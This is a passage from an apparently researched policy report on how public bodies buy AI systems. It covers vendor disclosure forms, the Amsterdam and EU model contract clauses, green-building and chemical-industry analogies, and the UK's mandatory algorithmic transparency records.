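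The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence on the forms' content. It comes from interviews with people the researchers found largely through the coalition, who were therefore likely to value its work. The study also included no comparison with agencies that simply telephoned the vendor and asked good questions. The benefit depends on the official having time for a second conversation, and a vendor that gives a vague answer on the form might give another on the telephone.

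Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that local governments treat the form as a starting point and plan for follow-up questions in their purchasing process. Because the form is not enough for a rigorous technical evaluation, they suggest adding independent audits, system tests or small trials in a controlled setting. They also advise policymakers to consider the same weaknesses before adopting any regime that relies on companies' own reports, including compulsory ones, although they did not study compulsory disclosure.

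The advice on testing is sound but hard to follow for the agencies that need it most. A town without anyone who can interpret a performance figure is unlikely to have anyone who can run a trial. Sharing the work would help, and the study recommends that the coalition let governments share their experiences as buyers. The coalition's guide described this as a feature of the registry in March 2024, but researchers were still recommending it two years later, which suggests that it had not become common practice. It may be the most promising recommendation, because a city that has used a product for a year can report how often it goes wrong and has no reason to advertise it.

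### Is the FactSheet a procurement norm?

The coalition set out to create a procurement norm. When its members prepared to vote on the first version in December 2023, the stated purpose was to "publicly state we expect this from vendors". The tests of such a norm are whether buyers ask for disclosure, vendors prepare for it and unprepared vendors lose business.

Some buyers do ask vendors for disclosure. The coalition's template for an AI policy requires vendors to complete the FactSheet, so an agency that adopts the template makes the voluntary form mandatory under its policy. It is unclear how many agencies have done so. The coalition aimed for 100 agencies to adopt policies or practices based on its templates by March 2025, and later reported that members had done this, but gave no number. Kuehnert and colleagues call the form widely adopted, with hundreds of vendors and more than 300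 public bodies using it. They cite Sharma and Adler's *The Power of the Collective Purse* (2024), which gives a count of more than 300 coalition members but no figure for vendors. Membership in the coalition does not mean that an agency uses the form.

The 39 forms in the study were ready before any particular buyer asked for them, which is evidence of a small change in the market. Sharma and Adler report that members had struggled to get vendors to complete the form when they asked alone, and did better once they asked together. But the forms mostly describe what the product is for, so an official who wants to know how often it is wrong will usually have to ask the vendor again.

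The evidence is weakest on whether vendors lose anything by not disclosing. In 2024 the GovAI Coalition planned to give vendors with a FactSheet priority for product demonstrations, so a company without one might have waited longer for a slot. Sharma and Adler expected the registry to work as an unofficial list of approved vendors, which would be a much larger advantage, but they warned that large companies might still have more leverage than the coalition. No source reports a vendor that lost points or a sale because its FactSheet was missing or empty.

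The coalition has therefore made it more normal for vendors to hand over a form, at least among small companies that want government customers, but handing over test results is not yet normal. A city could help change this on its own by awarding points for the performance answer when it scores bids, or by requiring an accurate, current FactSheet in the contract, as the coalition's own vendor agreement does.

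## Can contract clauses make voluntary guidance enforceable?

A city can require accurate FactSheets in its contracts, and it can do the same with most other voluntary guidance. A model clause is optional until the buyer and the vendor sign a contract containing it, after which the buyer can enforce it in court.

Writing voluntary guidance into a contract helps only if the vendor agrees to sign, the wording is precise enough for the buyer to prove a breach, and the buyer checks compliance. The best-documented attempt began in Amsterdam and later became a set of clauses for the whole EU.

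### Amsterdam's terms for algorithms

Amsterdam uses algorithmic systems to check parking and handle residents' reports. Jeroen Naves, a technology lawyer, explained the origin of the city's contract terms in slides for a European Commission (2021) webinar. The highest Dutch administrative court had ruled that public bodies must be able to explain how an algorithmic system reached a particular result. A city that buys a system cannot explain its results without the vendor's help, so Amsterdam made that help a condition of purchase.

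*Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023) dates the terms to 2018, but NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, the project's own account, puts the start of the work in late 2019. The later date seems right because a draft of the terms mentions city purchasing conditions from May 2020.

The drafters drew on voluntary texts, including the Ethics Guidelines of the EU's expert group. Those guidelines call for transparency, which vendors and residents can understand differently. Amsterdam dealt with this by splitting the word into separate duties:

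- Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose, the categories of data behind it, the risks the vendor found and what the vendor did about them. The city can ask for this in every purchase and may publish it.
- Technical transparency covers the source code, the development data and the specifications. The city can ask for these only when it needs them for an audit or to explain a decision.
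- Explainability means being able to tell one person why the system reached a result in their case, and which changes to the input would have led to a different one.

The split addresses the objection that disclosure gives away vendors' methods, which vendors also raised about the FactSheet. Under the City of Amsterdam's draft *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI voor het rechtvaardig gebruik* (where "AI" is short for the city's general purchasing conditions), a vendor can send its source code to an independent third party instead of to the city, and pays any extra cost.

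Under the draft, a vendor that fails to deliver an explanation during the contract is in breach however hard it tried, and it can't charge extra for the work. After the contract ends, the vendor only has to make an effort to provide one, and it can ask for a reasonable fee. This matters to a resident who appeals late, because the city may have changed vendors by then.

### The EU versions

Naves then redrafted the terms for other countries. Prinsen and Naves explained in their 2023 slides, *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*, that parts of the Amsterdam text made sense only under Dutch law. They also wanted buyers to have the main duties of the draft AI Act in their contracts before the Act took effect. A Commission-supported network of public buyers published the redrafted clauses in September 2023 and an update on 5 March 2025 (the update is reported in Inside Privacy's *EU's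 Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*). The clauses are not binding, and the Commission does not treat them as its official position.

The table compares the Amsterdam draft with the two EU versions for high-risk systems. The last column follows the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025).

| Subject | Amsterdam draft | EU, 2023 | EU, 2025 |
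|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Software that predicts, decides or advises using data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic | Whatever the parties list in an annex | The AI Act's definition, which the parties specify further in an annex |
| Accuracy | Vendor declares that the system works "accurately and correctly" | "Appropriate level", with figures left to an annex | Same |
| Explaining one person's result | Required, including which changes to the input would alter it | Required, with the same content | Optional, and without the part about changes to the input |
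| Source code | On request, for an audit | Optional | Optional |
| Vendor's quality management system | Not mentioned | Optional | Required |
| Audit by the buyer | Up to once a year | Once a year or after a substantial change | Same |

Commentators have called the 2025 update minor, which is true except for its change to explanations. The EU text for the riskiest systems now lets the buyer choose whether to require explanations of individual results, which were the subject of the court ruling behind the Amsterdam terms. A vendor still has to make the system transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output. But a buyer that expects appeals should keep the optional article, and should probably restore the 2023 sentence that the update omits.

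Buyers can also use a light version of the clauses for systems that the Act does not class as high-risk. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* compares the 2025 texts article by article. The light version has 15 articles, while the high-risk version has 21. It leaves out the quality management system, the vendor's pre-delivery compliance check, the register and the audit. But it requires the vendor to help with explanations and with an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, both of which are optional in the high-risk version. The drafters may have reasoned that the Act already covers these for high-risk systems.

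The light version's lack of an audit right is the greater loss. Suppose a welfare agency buys a points formula for fraud checks, which probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The agency can still bring the formula under the clauses by listing it in the annex, so contracts can cover software that the Act does not. If the agency picks the light version, however, it gets the vendor's technical documentation and access to the system's logs, but no right to audit whether the vendor is keeping its promises.

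According to the official commentary, which the Oregon State Bar quotes, the clauses are meant for use until the AI Act fully applies. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so the clauses will be needed for longer than their drafters expected.

### Article 8 and its blank annex

Article 8 of the high-risk version requires the vendor to ensure an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness (whether a system copes with errors and unexpected input) and cybersecurity. Annex G contains the accuracy levels and metrics, and Annex H lists the security and robustness measures that the vendor must take before delivery. The vendor's duties under the AI Act still apply.

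Annex G consists of one instruction to the buyer: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Annex H contains a similar prompt and two general paragraphs about resilience to faults and to attackers, such as those who tamper with the training data.

Once Annex G contains a number, the other articles give the buyer many ways to act on it. The vendor must test the system against predefined metrics and thresholds before delivery, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The system must comply until the contract ends. If an audit finds a defect, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline, and a vendor that misses it is automatically in default. If Annex G contains no number, the buyer has to argue about what was "appropriate".

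Choosing a performance figure for a contract is difficult. In an invented example, a city receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. System A is useless because it flags no claims. System B flags 500 claims, 150 of them fraudulent. If accuracy means the share of all claims classified correctly, A scores 98% and B scores 96%.

| What the city writes in Annex G | System A (flags nobody) | System B (flags 500) |
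|---|---|---|
| Nothing | City must argue that the level is not "appropriate" | Same |
| At least 95% accuracy | Passes with 98% | Passes with 96% |
| Finds at least 70% of fraud, and at least half of flagged claims are fraudulent | Fails, finds none | Fails, finds 75% but only 30% of flagged claims are fraudulent |

An official without statistical training would reasonably write the second entry, and the contract would then not protect the city against either system. Under System B, the city would investigate 350 innocent people. The third entry rules out both systems, but to measure it the city must also check a random sample of claims that the system did not flag. The annex should state who pays for these checks.

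### "Regulation by contract"

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor at the University of Bristol, is the main critic of the clauses. When the 2023 version came out, he called it "primarily an empty regulatory shell". Two years later, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he returned to Article 8 as his main example and found that nothing of substance had changed.

A buyer can fill in a blank annex by referring to a technical standard, negotiating a level with the vendor, or asking bidders to propose one. Industry has a large say in writing standards, and in a negotiation the vendor knows far more about the product. Sanchez-Graells therefore concludes that the buyer ends up as a "rule-taker" in all three cases. A few skilled buyers could fill in the annexes properly, but they would probably have written similar terms anyway. So the clauses give the least help to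 the buyers who need it most, and they may do harm if an inexperienced buyer signs them and believes it has dealt with the risks.

Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, calls the wider strategy "regulation by contract" and applies the criticism to the UK, which had no AI statute and left much to public buyers. Governments that rely on it assume the buyer is the stronger party and sets the rules. A related policy briefing, the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, adds that buyers have a conflict of interest, because the agency that would have to enforce the clause also wants the system running. Procurement law also restricts how narrowly a buyer may prescribe a technical solution.

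Parts of the 2025 text support the criticism. Under Article 2 the vendor judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and under Article 11 it checks its own compliance before delivery. The clauses also don't cover liability or payment, which the parties settle in the main contract. If that contract caps the vendor's liability at a small sum, putting the vendor in default achieves little.

The point about standards is now weaker. The 2023 article on logs, the automatic records of what a system does, referred vendors to recognised standards where these existed. The update removed the reference and did not replace it with a detailed requirement.

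"Empty shell" describes Article 8 well, but several other articles work with little or no input from the buyer. The vendor may use the buyer's data only for the contract unless an annex allows other uses, and must keep the logs and hand them over at the end. The definition of the system's intended purpose includes the vendor's sales materials, so a vendor that advertises a chatbot for benefits advice cannot easily claim later that it was meant only for questions about opening hours. Without these clauses, an unskilled buyer will usually sign the vendor's standard contract, which is unlikely to include any of these protections.

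The complacency argument is a prediction. It is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared buyers who used the clauses with buyers who didn't.

Sanchez-Graells proposes two remedies. The University of Bristol briefing recommends the larger one, an independent authority that would license public bodies to use AI and certify the standards that contracts refer to. This would spare a small town judgments it lacks the expertise to make, although the authority would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. The smaller remedy is a library of worked-out options for each annex, so that a buyer of translation software, for example, could choose from a few tested ways of measuring errors.

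### The drafters' case

The drafters do not appear to have answered Sanchez-Graells directly, but they had already explained most of their choices. At the 2021 European Commission webinar, Naves said that quality standards were still under development, so the clauses concentrated on process, above all on continuous risk management. No single accuracy level could suit both a parking camera and a chatbot, so the clauses had to leave some blanks, but they could still have included examples.

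Prinsen and Naves list contract clauses as one of four instruments Amsterdam used, alongside a governance framework, an audit framework and a public register of algorithms. A city with all four has people whose job is to ask what belongs in the contract annex. A town that downloads only the clauses is at greater risk of complacency.

The NGI account also argues that contract terms force people to define their words. People can adopt transparency as a principle without agreeing on what it means, but a lawyer drafting a contract has to decide which documents a vendor must hand over, and when. Amsterdam's three definitions are good evidence for this, because they are more precise than most of the ethical guidance they came from and let vendors see in advance what a city will ask for.

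Both EU versions leave the judgment to the buyer. Naves told public bodies to assess case by case whether the clauses were sufficient and proportionate, and under the 2025 text, whoever adopts the clauses is fully responsible for their use. The warning is fair, but it leaves inexperienced buyers with the assessment they are least able to make.

### Other help for buyers

The GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement is an addendum that a US agency can attach to its own contract. According to Johnson and colleagues, its terms require the vendor to prepare a plan for AI incidents, repair any damage they cause, and give the agency a way to monitor and audit performance. Many employees in the seven cities they studied had used the agreement's language, but most cities adopted only the items that mattered most to them. This is sensible for each city, but it means a vendor faces a different contract in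 each one.

*AI Procurement in a Box*, which Dubai's utility DEWA helped launch, covers earlier stages of procurement. It combines guidelines with a workbook and encourages buyers to describe their problem before asking for a particular product. IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for buying AI, from defining the problem and evaluating vendors to negotiating and monitoring the contract. Either could help an official decide what Annex G should contain. Neither specifies an error rate for a given product, and both are voluntary unless a contract or policy mandate refers to them.

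### Who has used the clauses?

The best evidence that public buyers use such clauses comes from the Netherlands. According to NGI, by mid-2021 several municipalities, regional governments and agencies were introducing Amsterdam's terms and collecting vendors' comments for a second version. TenderNed, the Dutch government's portal for publishing tender documents, has the Amsterdam draft and two documents with similar terms, *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* and *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*. At least some vendors therefore probably saw these terms while preparing a bid.

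The idea then moved into ordinary IT purchasing through GIBIT, a set of standard terms for Dutch municipalities. Explanatory notes from the municipality of Zwolle describe a new article on algorithmic applications and a new definition for it. The municipality of Roosendaal formally adopted the terms, including that article, in its *Inkoopvoorwaarden GIBIT 2023* (2025). The terms in the official gazette, Gemeenteblad (2024), appear to be the same, and the core of their definition matches Amsterdam's word for word.

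An official in Roosendaal who buys software on the town's standard terms gets an article on algorithms, even without having heard of AI ethics or chosen a model clause. This is probably the most important result of the Amsterdam project, and it is evidence for the third level, a changed procedure. It is also better evidence of shared language than a common definition in two sets of principles, because here the definition determines when a vendor has extra duties.

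There is less evidence about the use of the EU clauses. They have been translated, and the translations include a Swedish light version, the European Commission's *Standardavtalsklausuler för offentlig upphandling av AI-system utan hög risk* (2025). The OECD's policy catalogue has listed the light version since May 2026. The drafters asked public bodies to report their use of the clauses to Public Sector Tech Watch, a Commission site. Inside Privacy mentions the site's more than 900 entries, but these are examples of AI in government, not of contracts that use the clauses. The Oregon State Bar article calls the clauses "battle-tested" but names no contract that contains them.

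There seems to be no public record of a public body auditing a vendor under any of these terms, putting one in default or going to court. This does not prove that the terms failed, since contract disputes often stay private and a vendor may fix a problem knowing that the buyer could enforce the clause. But the claim that the terms are enforceable rests on their wording rather than on a case.

### Purchases without a negotiation

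A clause can help only if someone negotiates the contract, but US cities get most of their AI through routes that skip negotiation, such as purchasing cards. Johnson and colleagues found that cities then accept the vendor's terms of use unchanged, and those terms become the contract.

A procurement director told the researchers that cities use the spending limits behind these routes to "triage risk", with price as the measure. This works for desks and buses but badly for AI, because a cheap tool can do serious harm. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. In the best-known example, Palantir donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans, so the city paid nothing for a system with consequences for people's liberty.

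Cities also differ in who decides on purchases. In one, departments such as the police and the schools had long run their own affairs and did not have to consult the IT office, and an IT leader there often learned of smaller purchases only afterward. In a second, every employee has to open a ticket for an IT review before buying software. A third requires a central review and a contract for anything that involves a vendor, even a gift. With the same model clauses, the third city could attach AI terms to almost everything it acquires, while the first could attach them to very little.

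A city can also acquire AI through a contract it signed years ago, when the vendor adds AI features to an old product. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others could not switch off AI features in office software that their staff depended on. The EU clauses cover substantial changes to an AI system already under contract, but not AI added later to an ordinary product. To prevent such additions, a city would need a term in all its software contracts, such as one that keeps new AI features off until the city agrees.

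After a contract is signed, someone has to use the rights in it. One city bought a gunshot detection system whose vendor supplied neither performance evaluations nor advice on doing them, so the staff invented their own metrics. Some employees in the study liked doing such work because it kept the vendor from reporting selectively, but many others thought monitoring was the vendor's job. In a city that leaves monitoring to the vendor, an annual right to audit will probably go unused, especially since the buyer pays for the auditor under both the Amsterdam draft and the EU clauses.

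### Bargaining power

Vendors can also refuse. Cities told Johnson and colleagues that some vendors would not amend their contracts or answer basic questions, such as whether they would train models on the city's data or how accuracy varied between demographic groups. The EU's high-risk clauses would require vendors to disclose much of this information. A vendor that won't answer a question voluntarily is unlikely to sign a contract that requires an answer, unless it would otherwise lose the sale.

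One drone company, by contrast, openly described the limits of its technology, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate. A contract clause would place little burden on such a company, but it would matter more with the other vendors.

The consequences of a refusal depend on whether the buyer can go elsewhere, which is often difficult in the UK. Lyu and colleagues cite a figure of more than £1 billion in contract value for Microsoft since 2018, nearly three times the total for Palantir, the second-largest supplier, and far more than the rest of the market combined. The paper does not separate AI products from other software, or councils from central government, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a single council faces. However, the interviews also suggest that councils have limited choice. One participant described a market of very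 few specialist providers that wanted to add their own proprietary AI and then charge councils for it. A council whose case records are in such a provider's system can't credibly threaten to leave over an annex.

A buyer has the most leverage before it picks a winner, so it should put the clauses in the invitation to bid. It can also ask bidders to propose their own accuracy levels, score the proposals, and copy the winner's figure into Annex G. Sanchez-Graells counts this as the vendor setting the rules, which is true when there is only one bidder. With three bidders and a common test, the winner has to keep a promise it made to beat its competitors.

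Johnson and colleagues found that cities that "piggybacked" on another government's contract often did not renegotiate it, so they could not add AI terms. But if the first government had secured good terms, the cities that joined later would presumably have received them too, even without bargaining power or expertise of their own.

Some employees in the study were frustrated at having to argue with each vendor for openness about how it would use residents' data. They doubted that cities should have to bargain over this, and thought the law should make such openness a condition of selling in the market.

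## Can government purchasing turn a voluntary standard into a market norm?

A city that fails to persuade one vendor may still influence the whole market if enough public buyers demand the same thing, because vendors may then start supplying it to everyone, including customers who never asked for it. The hope in a Carnegie Endowment article (2024) is that the GovAI Coalition's clauses and California's purchasing will have this effect. California has a budget of $310.8 billion, though most of it is unrelated to AI. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues more generally that suppliers adapt to governments' purchasing standards because the contracts are lucrative.

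No published study appears to have measured whether government purchasing turns a voluntary standard for responsible AI into a market norm. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) is the closest study, and it examines Chinese facial recognition companies with public security contracts. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance data went on to develop more commercial software. So a government contract can change what an AI company offers its other customers. But these companies received valuable data, whereas a disclosure or testing requirement costs a vendor money.

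The best evidence about standards comes from green building.

### Green building rules in California

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a certification scheme that the non-profit US Green Building Council started in 1998. A developer registers a project and earns points for measures that range from installing bicycle racks to cleaning up a polluted site. If the finished building has enough points, it gets a certificate at one of four levels. The scheme is voluntary for developers, but in the 2000s some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet its standards. Irvine, for example, adopted a policy in 2005 that covered new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet.

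Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined whether private developers in such cities also took up LEED faster, although the policies did not apply to them. They used data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Because the cities with a policy were larger, richer and better educated than the rest, Simcoe and Toffel matched them with cities that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a sign of environmental preferences. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without one, and the two groups did not differ significantly in income, education or support for environmental ballot measures. The matched sample excluded the four largest cities, which had no suitable match, and seven cities that also imposed green rules on private buildings.

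The cities followed their own policies, registering about 0.6 more government buildings a year than the cities they were matched with. Simcoe and Toffel then counted private projects and "accredited professionals", the architects, engineers and contractors who had passed an exam on the standard. They did the same for 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city with one.

| What Simcoe and Toffel counted | Extra for each year since the policy began | Average total per city, 2001–2008 | Does the effect hold when they compare each city with its own past? |
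|---|---|---|---|
| Private LEED projects, cities with a policy | 2.1 | 7.4 | Positive, but not statistically significant |
| Private LEED projects, neighbouring cities | 0.15 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Accredited professionals, cities with a policy | 9.2 (significant only at the 10% level) | 40.8 | Positive, but not statistically significant |
| Accredited professionals, neighbouring cities | 0.7 | 7.2 | Yes |

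Simcoe and Toffel describe the 2.1 extra projects as a 30% increase, which is easy to misread because it compares one year's extra projects with an eight-year average of 7.4. A city whose policy had run for three years would have had about six extra projects, a large effect relative to that average. That may be why NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), a summary of an earlier version of their paper, reports that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in these cities.

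The last column of the table calls for caution. With only 26 cities, the estimates for the cities that adopted a policy become too imprecise once each city serves as its own baseline. The neighbouring cities give a larger sample and a useful check, because their planning officials had no green policy of their own to promote. But even before the policies took effect, professionals there were gaining accreditation faster than those in the matched cities. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate before a policy may have prompted architects to prepare. The region might also have been turning towards green building anyway.

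### Why LEED spread

The policies' effect was no larger in cities with greener residents. It should have been if the policies had simply advertised LEED to people who would have wanted it had they known about it. The effect also varied little with city size. If public demand had made green materials and expertise cheaper, by giving suppliers more business or more competitors, the effect should have been largest in small cities, where few suppliers compete.

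Simcoe and Toffel favour a different explanation, a deadlock between suppliers and buyers. An architect has little reason to study for the exam before clients want LEED buildings, and a developer has little reason to commission one while few local architects know the standard. A city that commits to LEED for its own buildings guarantees work for people who learn it, and private developers can then hire the same people. This would also explain the effect on neighbouring cities, since architects and contractors work across city limits. The median distance between a building site and the office of its architect or main contractor was 28 miles.

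A deadlock is possible only if each side responds to the other. To test this, Simcoe and Toffel looked at 244 cities with no policy. They used policies adopted 25 to 50 miles away as an outside influence on the supply of professionals, assuming that these policies affected local developers in no other way. They estimated that doubling the number of accredited professionals nearby would add about 0.4 private projects per city by 2008. They then used local building activity as an outside influence on private projects, and estimated that each project led to about three more accredited professionals. These effects are necessary for a deadlock but do not prove that one existed, and Simcoe and Toffel acknowledge that they did not test the explanation directly. Their assumption about distant policies also may not hold, because enthusiasm for green building could have spread across a region in other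 ways.

The study measured how widely developers used the standard, not its effect on the environment. Clay, Severnini and Sun, in *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, compared federal buildings that had a LEED-certified retrofit with similar buildings. They found no significant energy savings on average, although saving energy was an explicit federal goal. One reason was that owners could earn their points in other categories. Buildings that scored well on energy did become noticeably more efficient. Dubai's self-assessment also lets a high total hide a gap in one area. An AI buyer who cares about error rates should therefore set a requirement for them, whatever the total score.

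### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, also a private standard, had much less effect. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, launched it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

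Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so each company set its own targets. Once a year it assessed its own progress and sent in the result, signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

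King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked the results against emissions that companies had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from looking responsible.

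Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year for whole companies. The difference was no longer statistically significant in models that allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that membership slowed improvement is weak. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Compared with 1987–1989, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined.

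Their models explain only a small part of the differences in improvement, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. Still, the result is a warning for any AI scheme that lets vendors describe themselves, because a vendor with a poor product has a good reason to fill in a form if nobody checks the answers.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can judge its performance. Their example was the nuclear industry's safety institute, which could rely on a government regulator to act against a plant. The chemical association later moved in this direction, requiring its members to obtain third-party certification from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research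 with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise".

Later studies of certification are less favorable. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. A likely explanation for the emissions result is that the original codes did not set an emissions level. If the certifiers were still checking management practices, a plant could pass without polluting any less. An outside check on an AI vendor's paperwork could fail in the same way.

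### How AI purchasing compares

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings where government buys only a small share of the product, where complying brings few direct benefits, or where standards and technologies are already mature. AI standards are not mature, which leaves room for public buyers to influence them. The other two conditions look less favorable, since government may buy only a small share of AI products and complying may bring few direct benefits.

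| Condition | LEED in California | Responsible Care | AI that public bodies buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's share of the market | About 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction | No role for public buyers | Probably small for general products, large for specialised ones |
| Private benefit of complying | Rents 3% to 5% higher, according to several studies | A better reputation for the whole industry | Unmeasured |
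| One measurable standard | Yes, with points and four levels | No, companies set their own targets | No |
| Who certifies | The body behind the standard, once the building is complete | Nobody outside the company until 2005 | Nobody for accuracy or bias |
| Who had to comply | Cities, for their own buildings | Members of the association | Vendors, where an agency insists |

Forrester's *The US Government Tech Market Enters A New Phase Of Change* projects that all levels of US government will account for 12.3% of the country's technology spending in 2026, or $357 billion out of $2.9 trillion. That is less than half of government's share of construction spending, and it includes the cost of governments' own technology staff, which gives vendors no incentive. The figure covers all technology, so the share for AI could be different.

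IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports that the Department of Defense holds 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts, about $90.7 billion, while all other federal agencies together account for about $1 billion. A welfare or transport department that wants vendors to test for bias therefore has very little buying power unless the military wants the same thing. Most of the pressure would have to come from states and cities, which these figures leave out.

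These averages don't show that government is almost the only customer for some products, such as software that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks or helps police decide where to patrol. Public buyers could set the norm in those markets if they agreed on one, although vendors have more power to refuse in a market with few suppliers, like the one Lyu and colleagues describe for UK councils. But private customers hardly buy such products, so the norm would not spread beyond government. A norm could spread from public to private customers for products that both buy, such as translation tools and general chatbots, but government is a minor customer for those.

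Construction is a local business, so one medium-sized city could give local architects a reason to take an exam. A software company sells nationally or worldwide and would hardly notice one such city, which is a good argument for buying as a coalition. But if public buyers did get vendors to start testing, the practice might spread further than LEED did. A developer has to pay for green features again in every building, while a vendor that has tested its product for one city can send the results to every other customer at almost no cost.

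The private benefit of complying is the hardest condition to judge. LEED certification could pay for itself, since the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project and owners could charge higher rents for certified buildings. *Crafting an AI Compass*, a study of how global AI standards affect companies, describes possible gains from following a standard, such as less uncertainty and better compatibility between products, but also the risk that standards constrain companies. No one seems to have estimated how much more a customer will pay for an AI product with published error rates. Hospitals and banks might pay something because they also answer for mistakes, but a customer who wants a chatbot to draft emails probably wouldn't.

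The lack of a measurable standard is a more basic problem, because public buyers can't demand the same thing until they agree on what it is. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, points out that cities already buy risky goods, such as water treatment chemicals and emergency equipment, using clear performance standards and independent testing. Royall believes public sector AI still needs performance benchmarks.

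Cities could start with a benchmark for one use of AI, such as speech transcription, which already has an accepted measure, word error rate. A group of cities could record council meetings with a range of accents, have people transcribe them, and run every vendor's product on the same recordings. Vendors would then have a clear target and buyers would have a figure they could compare, neither of which the FactSheet's open questions provide. The cities would have to keep changing the recordings, or vendors could tune their products to the test.

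They would also have to choose the test carefully. Simcoe and Toffel warn that a purchasing policy can lock a market into one standard, which is most worrying if companies wrote that standard to prevent stricter regulation. A sharp pass mark can also discourage suppliers from doing better than the minimum.

Someone would then have to run the tests and vouch for the results. The spread of SOC 2 certificates shows that software companies will submit to outside examination when customers expect it. LEED also had thousands of accredited people who took their skills from public projects to private ones. The nearest equivalent for AI would be trained testers who work for a city on one contract and a hospital on the next. A purchasing rule would create work for these testers if it paid for testing, but not if it only required a form that the vendor's marketing staff could complete.

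Finally, LEED was voluntary for private developers but compulsory for the cities' own buildings, and because the cities had committed in advance, builders could count on the demand. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet is optional for members, so a vendor deciding whether to pay for tests cannot know how many sales depend on them. Agencies would give vendors a much better reason to prepare if they put a testing requirement into their purchasing policies and announced its start date.

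## Do binding rules produce more compliance?

Comparing how much an instrument is used before and after a government makes it compulsory gives some idea of what obligation adds, because the instrument itself stays much the same. Use of the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) template was voluntary from November 2021, and on 6 February 2024 the government announced that central departments had to use it.

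The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) is a UK government policy mandate that lists the bodies and tools it covers but sets no penalty for non-compliance. It binds government departments and their agencies that deal with the public, but is voluntary for councils. A body under the mandate must publish a record for each tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences a decision that affects them.

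### UK records before and after the mandate

Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counts 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. The other six came from the two and a half years before that. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to the OECD.

| Period | Length | New records | Records per month |
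|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to May 2024, almost all voluntary | 30 months | 6 | 0.2 |
| May 2024 to May 2025, mandatory | 12 months | 53 | 4.4 |
| May 2025 to April 2026, mandatory | 11 months | 66 | 6.0 |

The rate rose more than twentyfold. Departments were probably using more algorithmic tools in 2025 than in 2022, but hardly twenty times as many.

The announcement alone seems to have had little effect. The Government Digital Service published 36 of the 53 records in the "last few months" before its article, probably after December 2024, when the scope policy first specified which tools counted. *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* (2025), an Open Forum article by University of Sydney researchers, cites a late-2024 newspaper report that many UK departments had failed to list their AI.

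Elena Hess-Rheingans, whose job was to get departments to use the standard, gave a similar account in the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*. Ministers had agreed to the mandate, but this did not prompt teams to send in records. Her team therefore approached departments in phases and worked with their chief data officers to find the tools that needed a record. From July 2025 it also ran support sessions for individual public bodies. Meanwhile, the government had put the records on a searchable page, and it simplified the template in May 2025.

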